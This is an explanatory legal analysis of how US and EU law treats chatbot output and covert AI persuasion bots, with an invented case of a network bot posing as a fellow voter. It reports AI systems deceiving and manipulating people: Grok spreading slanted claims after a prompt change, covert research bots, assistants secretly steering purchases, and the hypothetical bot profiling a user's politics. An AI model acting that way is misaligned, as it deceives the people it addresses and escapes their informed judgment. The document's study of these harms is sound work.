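American law gives platforms broad protection for what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but not Meta.

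The protection covers only information from "another" information content provider, which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore be the host of one sentence on a page and the author of the next. Villanueva (2026) applies this to Grok in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*. If a user makes a fake war video elsewhere and posts it on X, the video is somebody else's information and X is in a strong position. If Grok then tells people that the video is genuine, the harmful statement is Grok's answer, which the user did not write.

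X could reply that Grok is a neutral tool. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, a federal appeals court protected a site whose recommendations and notifications merely helped users communicate. Grok also builds its answers partly from other people's posts and articles, and the user supplies the question. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) accepts that neither the user nor the chatbot is the sole speaker.

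Other cases limit this protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the same court denied it to a site that made users answer discriminatory questions, because the site had helped develop the unlawful content. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, a different appeals court allowed claims against a company whose processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was at least partly the author of the dossiers sold through its marketplace. That reasoning could also apply to the profiles an operator compiles to tailor its messages.

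These cases make it hard to see how Section 230 could cover a false accusation that Grok made up. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, thinks it does not protect AI output, according to Reason. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not raise it as a defence. But when Villanueva wrote in April 2026, no court had set a clear rule for a chatbot built into a platform. By July, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reported only that courts seemed more reluctant to dismiss such cases at the start. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March over sexual images, and their suit may test the question further.

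By the same reasoning, X probably has protection for a note that an outside group's system writes, but not for one that its own AI writes, even though volunteers approved both. A forum's host would probably have protection for what a moderator's bot writes, but the moderator would not, because the moderator set up the system that produced the words.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

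Losing Section 230 protection does not by itself make a company liable. A plaintiff still needs a legal claim, and the company can invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech.

The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate posts. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis and did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform is still expressing anything if it leaves the selection to an AI. The justices did not have to decide how the law treats text that an AI writes.

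In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. It does not bind other judges, and it left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

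There are good arguments for and against protecting a chatbot's answers as speech. A model has no opinions to express, and nobody at the company chose the words of a particular answer. But people have an interest in reading what a chatbot writes, and a government that could freely forbid certain answers would control a large part of what they learn. The argument for protection is strongest when a company deliberately gives its model a point of view. If xAI had openly ordered Grok to talk about South Africa in the May episode, those replies would look more like the company's own speech than anything else Grok wrote, and they would also be the hardest to treat as someone else's under Section 230. One appeals court made that connection in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), when it treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression and therefore outside Section 230.

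### Defamation suits

Even protected speech can be defamatory. In general, a plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault, and caused harm. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult to prove when a program wrote the statement.

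OpenAI won the first major ruling. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial. It found that the journalist had not believed the output, that a reasonable reader would have heeded ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its AI's false statements about him, but they settled in August 2025, so the case set no precedent. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, claiming more concrete losses. It says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

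Grok's public replies would be harder to defend than the answer about Walters. That answer went to one sceptical journalist in a private chat, while Grok's replies can appear under a popular post after someone asks for a fact-check. A general warning about mistakes is less convincing when people use the product to check facts.

However, defamation law would not have helped anyone misled in May 2025, because a false claim about a whole country's politics does not defame an identifiable person. Most slanted or manipulative political messages are lawful for the same reason.

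### Deceptive practices and undisclosed bots

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even if no one has been defamed, because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and leaving out a crucial fact can be enough. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

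Villanueva thinks this law fits Grok better than Section 230 does, because it concerns how X presents its product. If the design encourages people to treat Grok as a fact-checker, the company should have evidence that it works as one. The FTC applied that principle in 2025 to a company that had advertised the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. The principle would also apply to a shopping assistant that secretly favours sponsors. Only the FTC can enforce this law, though, and the agency's priorities change with the government. It has already cancelled a 2024 order against the maker of an AI writing tool, saying that the order unduly burdened innovation. The FTC also generally has no power over non-profits, so it usually couldn't act against a university that ran covert bots.

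California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in the state while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot.

Those limits exclude most of the automated replies in these experiments. The Zurich accounts hid that they were AI, but they were arguing about opinions and had nothing to sell. Counterspeech bots try to change how people behave online, not what they buy or how they vote. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or almost all automated, so an operator who has a person approve each message could argue that it does not apply. The law places no duty on platforms. A newer Californian law, in force since January 2026,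 requires companion chatbots to identify themselves when a reasonable person might take them for human, but it probably doesn't cover an account that only posts replies on a forum.

Even a much broader disclosure law would not have helped in the May episode, because users knew that Grok was a machine but not that somebody had told it what to say.

### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must show that the company was careless or worse.

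The case for strict liability is largely that the company holds the evidence. Someone whom Grok falsely accuses of a crime can prove that the reply exists, but not who changed the prompt, what tests the company ran or whether it had seen the same error before. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove those things. The company would also have a reason to prevent errors that it currently has little reason to care about, and it would be liable for what a rogue employee does. Employers are already generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, but xAI could argue that a forbidden change to the prompt fell outside that.

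Strict liability for everything an AI writes, however, would punish a lot of useful speech. Grok answers more than a million fact-check requests a year, often on questions that divide professional fact-checkers. A company that had to pay for every mistake would have Grok refuse to discuss anyone who might sue, and those are often the people whose claims most need checking. The Supreme Court also held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that the Constitution bars states from imposing liability for defamation without fault, a rule that still applies at least on matters of public concern. Product liability partly avoids these problems. In the Garcia case, Conway let claims proceed over the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

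Fault-based liability avoids these problems but can be too easy to escape. Walters lost partly because OpenAI had taken steps to reduce errors and had warned users that some remained. If a warning is always enough, operators will have little reason to do more.

A better rule would keep the requirement of fault but make it easier to prove. Once someone shows that an automated account published a false statement about them, the operator could have to produce the prompt, the record of changes to it and any earlier complaints. If it didn't, the court would presume it had been careless. After a credible complaint, leaving the statement up or letting the bot repeat it would itself count as fault. Strict liability makes more sense for duties an operator can always meet without judging contested facts, such as disclosing that its account is automated or that someone has paid for a recommendation.

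Neither rule suits the harm of May 2025. Thousands of people read a misleading answer, and each of them lost too little to justify a lawsuit. A regulator with the power to inspect prompts and impose fines could deal with that better than a court awarding damages, although an American regulator that policed the political slant of answers would face a First Amendment challenge. It would face less legal risk if it required companies to record every change to a public chatbot's instructions and disclose the ones that favour a cause or a customer.

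The volunteer moderator also needs different treatment from SpaceXAI. Unlimited liability for mistakes that no testing would have revealed would stop volunteers from using these tools. The developer is better able to bear the cost of such mistakes because it earns money from the model and can spread the cost over all its customers.

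## European Union law applied to an automated reply

The European Union has no single law on automated persuasion, but four regulations could apply to the same message: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and a newer regulation on political advertising. An operator must comply with each one that applies. American law depends a lot on who counts as the speaker of a chatbot's reply, while the European rules depend more on how the operator influenced someone, what data it used and what it told them.

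In an invented case, Marta, who lives in Portugal, joins a discussion about rents on a social network with far more than 45 million users in the EU. Her comment blames immigrants and insults them. The network's own bot reads her last 200 posts. She has never named a party, but the bot infers from her remarks about hunting, fuel tax and a television presenter that she votes for the populist right. It then replies from an account called Rui, which looks like an ordinary member's: "I vote the way you do, and comments like this make it easy to ignore us. Rents are the real story. Make that point and leave out the insult." Nobody at the company reads the reply before it appears. The company built the bot to get people to delete abusive comments and write fewer of them.

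### Whether the reply is prohibited manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain uses of "subliminal" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

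The first condition is that somebody markets or uses an AI system, and the network plainly does. Marta has a good case on the second, which concerns technique. Rui doesn't vote, so the reply gives her false information to influence her, which is roughly how the Commission defines a deceptive technique. The Commission also gives the example of "personalised manipulation", in which a system uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. Nobody at the company needs to have planned the lie. Citing Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation by AI systems, the Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that learned manipulative techniques in training, so a system can legally count as manipulative without having intentions. An occasional invented fact is different if the company has warned users and taken suitable precautions.

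The third condition requires the technique to have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise would not have. Marta may delete her comment because she falsely believes it embarrassed a fellow voter. But the Commission excludes minor influence, and an experiment on X by Bär and colleagues suggested that one reply usually has little influence.

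The company's aim could matter more than the result, since the ban covers objective as well as effect. A system prompt telling the bot to pose as a supporter of each user's party would be strong evidence of that aim. An authority would still need a plausible link between the pretence and a changed decision, but it could act before any decision changed. It would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. If highly personalised manipulation makes that difficult, the European Commission allows it to consider the particular person instead.

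The case against the network probably fails on the fourth condition, which requires that the distorted behaviour cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be to Marta, another person or a group, and the main kinds are physical, psychological, financial and economic. If the bot succeeds, Marta becomes more polite, and the people she insulted are better off. She might be angry to learn who Rui was, but that is hardly significant harm.

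A different bot could meet the condition. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. Sabour and colleagues secretly instructed assistants to recommend scam-like purchases. Those assistants would come much closer to the ban than Rui does if their users had been spending real money.

#### Exploiting a vulnerability

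Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such a situation. Political opinion is not on the list. Marta may be unusually sensitive to the approval of people who vote as she does, but the Act does not treat that as a vulnerability.

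The result could change if Marta were fifteen, or if her posts described severe depression and the bot had learned that shaming her worked. Even then, the bot would have to distort her behaviour and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Another ban in Article 5 covers systems that infer political opinions, but only from biometric data, such as an image of someone's face. The AI Act does not prohibit inferring them from posts.

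#### What the ban leaves out

If the network had labelled the bot, explained that it was trying to reduce abuse, and given Marta accurate reasons to rewrite her comment, this would have been lawful persuasion, which the Commission excludes from the ban. The Commission's definition, as summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), depends on openness and respect for a person's autonomy. It resembles Akbulut and colleagues' 2026 definition of rational persuasion, which also requires transparent goals.

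Tailoring alone does not make a message manipulative. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission considers personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative". Even a thoroughly manipulative system falls outside the ban if it is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the same limit applies to "dark patterns", interface designs that trick people into choices.

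#### Whether the harm threshold is too high

One objection is that the threshold overlooks what is wrong with Rui's reply. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the company has done Marta a process harm by interfering with how she makes up her mind, and the good outcome doesn't cancel it. The threshold also suits operators who work at scale, because a network could mislead a million people about what their fellow voters think without significantly harming any one of them.

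Defenders of the harm requirement can reply that Article 5 is for the worst cases. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission says that this is partly why the bans should be interpreted narrowly. Without a harm requirement, officials would have to decide which of countless ordinary messages appealed improperly to emotion. Other laws can deal with lesser wrongs. Under EU consumer law, for example, a test is whether a commercial practice is likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. Nobody has to prove further harm, and even accurate information can break the rules if its presentation misleads.

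This argument is convincing for shopping, because consumer law could apply to a chatbot like the one that played down unsponsored books, even without proof that any reader was harmed. It is less convincing for Marta, who bought nothing. The Act covers harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, so an authority could try to add up the effects of a million replies. It would then have to show that slightly misleading a million people caused significant harm, which would be hard if the visible result was that people were more polite.

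### The duty to disclose the bot

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies whether or not there is any harm.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the original Act provided. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not postpone it. The part of the package on AI became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), under which software must be able to recognise their output as AI-made. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent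 guide to the changes, the only amendment to Article 50 itself concerns codes of practice.

The network has almost certainly broken the duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems covered. The duty applies even to a single exchange, and even if the person did not start it. Providers may stay silent only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. Rui's account is designed to make people think it belongs to a human.

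The notice must be clear, easy to distinguish from its surroundings and available by the first interaction. A sentence in the network's terms and conditions would not meet this requirement, nor would calling Rui an "assistant". The Polish bot on X would probably fail too, because it disclosed what it was only in its profile, where readers could easily miss it. Providers must also design a system to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

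#### Human senders and researchers

The European Commission exempts AI-written text from the duty in Article 50(1) if a person has properly reviewed it and sends it as the main participant in the conversation, but says that the mere possibility of human review is not enough. People operated the accounts in Bär and colleagues' experiment by hand, so the accounts might fall outside Article 50(1) today, even though the model's role was hidden.

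Researchers have a broader exemption, because the Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A university that repeated the Zurich experiment in the EU could argue that it had no duty under Article 50 to label its accounts. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply. Marta's network could not use this exemption by calling its bot an experiment, because it also runs the bot to moderate its service.

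#### What the notice leaves out

A label telling Marta that Rui is artificial satisfies Article 50(1). It doesn't have to mention that the system used 200 of her posts to guess how she votes and chose its argument accordingly. The European Commission says AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. If the bot counts as an agent, the reply would have to name the network.

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An automated reply asking someone to drop an insult hardly fits the kind of text this rule describes, though a public fact-check by a bot such as Grok fits better.

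### Whether a label would protect Marta

The Commission hopes that disclosure will let people adjust how far they trust what they read. The evidence that disclosure makes people harder to persuade is weak. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested how people responded to policy messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

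In one experiment described in Noels and colleagues' survey, people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Disclosure had little effect in a third experiment, which is closer to Marta's case because its messages were matched to the reader's personality. The studies of conspiracy beliefs also had conflicting results on whether a speaker is less persuasive when it is disclosed to be an AI.

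*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that telling people they are talking to an AI can even help the persuader. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their view. Tomaino and his co-author told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

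Participants in Tomaino's pilot studies thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they believed it had no real opinions or only fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in arguing with it. If he is right, labelling a reply as AI-written may make people less likely to argue back, which is one way they defend their opinions. But the topic was when to exercise, which few people care much about, and they might argue harder about immigration. Tomaino also compared people who knew they were talking to an AI with people who were told they were talking to a human, so his results do not show how a label affects people who would otherwise have been told nothing.

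None of these experiments tested a message like Rui's, which depends on a false claim about the speaker. A label would expose that claim, since a machine cannot vote the way Marta does. This might make the reply much less effective, whatever effect labels have on ordinary arguments about policy. Labels are useful even if they don't weaken a message, because Marta could decide not to spend her evening answering a bot, and she would know there was a company to complain about.

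### The inference about her politics

The network's most serious legal problem is probably the profile. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and a guess about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is wrong.

The network might rely on its contract with Marta as the legal basis for profiling her. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that basis only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. People can discuss rents without the network holding a political profile of them. A better argument is that the network has a legitimate interest in civil discussion. It would then have to show that profiling Marta was necessary for that interest and that her rights did not outweigh the interest.

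The network would find it hard to prove that using Marta's profile was necessary, because profiles have added little to persuasion in experiments. It could have read only her comment and still asked her to leave out the insult.

#### Political opinions as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for data revealing political opinions, health, religion and other sensitive matters, which a company may not process unless an exception applies. The rule probably covers the network even though Marta never stated her party. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that this made the data sensitive. In the *Meta* case, it added that the protection does not depend on whether the information is correct. The network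 would therefore need an exception even if Marta votes for the Greens.

Explicit consent is one exception. Marta's agreement to the terms of service when she joined would not qualify, because she would have to agree specifically to the network's use of her political opinions.

The network's best alternative is the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". If Marta had written on an open page that she votes for a particular party, the network could plausibly rely on the exception for that fact. But she published remarks about hunting and fuel tax, and the company inferred her politics from them. The Court considered a similar question in *Schrems v Meta* (2024) and held that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, for personalised advertising. Marta has published less about her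 politics than he did about his orientation.

#### Objecting, and automated decisions

If the network relies on legitimate interests, Marta has a right to object. If she does, the network must stop using her data in this way unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute, but a request to be polite is probably not marketing. The network must tell her about the right to object, clearly and separately from other information, by the time it first communicates with her, which would be hard to do while pretending to be Rui. She can also ask for a copy of her data, including the inference about her vote.

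Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone, but only if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. The system decided by itself to answer Marta, but one unwelcome reply is much less serious than losing a job or a loan.

The answer could change if the bot gave Marta a hostility score and the network later suspended accounts largely because of such scores. The scoring itself might then fall under Article 22. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as a decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it.

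The November 2025 package also contains amendments to the GDPR. These are separate from the AI regulation adopted in July. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendments as part of an effort to reduce companies' compliance costs.

### Why a reply brings no right of appeal

Users' rights against moderators under the Digital Services Act depend on what the moderator did. Article 17 requires a platform to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts someone because their content is illegal or breaks its rules. It covers removing, demoting or otherwise limiting the visibility of content, and suspending or ending payments, the service or an account. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about such decisions, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body.

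Rui's reply does none of these things, and Marta's comment and account remain in place. The network would have had to give her an explanation and an appeal if it had deleted the comment, but these articles require neither when it profiles her and lies to her. A platform can therefore use automated moderation speech to try to change people's behaviour without following the procedures that accompany removal. If the network also quietly showed her comment to fewer people, she would have a right to an explanation and an appeal for that restriction.

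Other parts of the Act are broader. It defines content moderation as activity aimed at "detecting, identifying and addressing" illegal content or content that breaks a platform's rules. A bot that finds abusive comments and answers them seems to fit. If so, the network must describe the bot in its terms and conditions, which have to cover its moderation tools, and include it in its transparency reports. These duties require the network to inform the public about the system in general, but not to tell Marta why she was chosen.

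Marta might still reach the complaints system indirectly. Anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal and appeal if it rejects the notice, so she could report Rui's reply as a breach of the AI Act or the GDPR. The network might object that the notice system is for users' content, not its own messages, and the text does not clearly settle this.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. A bot account that looks exactly like a member's could be part of such an interface, although the network would argue that the reply is content, not interface. The article also does not apply where the GDPR or consumer law already covers the practice, so it may add little here.

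#### Systemic risks

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment covers risks to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, among other subjects. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

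These duties address the harm that Article 5 of the AI Act handles badly, because they concern the whole system instead of one victim. An assessor could ask whether a million fake fellow voters would distort people's sense of public opinion, and whether the bot approaches one party's supporters more often than another's. For AI built into a very large platform, the July regulation now makes the risk assessments and audits the starting point for judging the system under the AI Act.

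The platform writes the first assessment itself and can leave things out, as X did with Grok. Marta has no right to demand that a network assess a particular bot.

### If the reply were about an election

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It covers messages from or on behalf of political actors, and messages designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or legislation. These messages are normally paid for or produced in-house, so a platform's own campaign could qualify.

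Rui's actual reply is about manners and almost certainly falls outside the rules on political advertising. Suppose it had ended, "That's why I'm voting against the rent cap on Sunday. You should too." The network could then use personal data to target the message only if it had collected that data from Marta herself and she had separately and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with her consent, it could not profile her using sensitive data such as political opinions, so choosing to address her because of how she votes would be unlawful.

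This is much stricter than the AI Act because nobody has to prove that the message changed a vote or harmed anyone. But it is also easy to avoid. A bot that made one party's supporters feel unwelcome, without mentioning a vote or a law, could affect politics and still be hard to classify as advertising.

### Where Marta could complain

| Complaint | Where it goes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited manipulation | The Commission's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
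| No notice that Rui is an AI | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Profiling her politics | Portugal's data protection authority | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Breach of the Digital Services Act | Portugal's Digital Services Coordinator, or the Commission for systemic risks | 6% of turnover |
| Unlawful targeting of a political advertisement | Portugal's data protection authority | €20 million or 4% of turnover |

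Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the limit for a large company. The European Union made the AI Office solely responsible for AI built into very large platforms. The office can inspect premises and demand access to a system and an explanation of it. If an outside company ran Rui, a national authority would normally handle the case. The Portuguese data protection authority would probably have to work with its counterpart in the country where the network has its European headquarters, often Ireland. Working together can take years.

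Marta could also sue for compensation under the GDPR. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess a man's party preference without his consent. The Court of Justice held that he had to show actual damage, not just a breach, but that his distress did not have to reach any threshold of seriousness for him to claim.

As of early December 2026, no fine under either Article 5(1)(a) or Article 50(1) of the AI Act appears to be public, and the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) has applied for only four months. Data protection authorities have gone further. In 2025 Italy's authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the European Commission after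 finding that it had unlawfully used people's political views to target advertisements on X. The advertisements promoted a law the Commission had proposed.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading blue verification marks, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Researchers' access to data is important in a case like Marta's because she thinks Rui is a person and has no reason to complain. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach report it, even if the system did not affect them. A researcher who noticed that hundreds of accounts always agreed with the politics of the people they corrected could therefore complain in her place.
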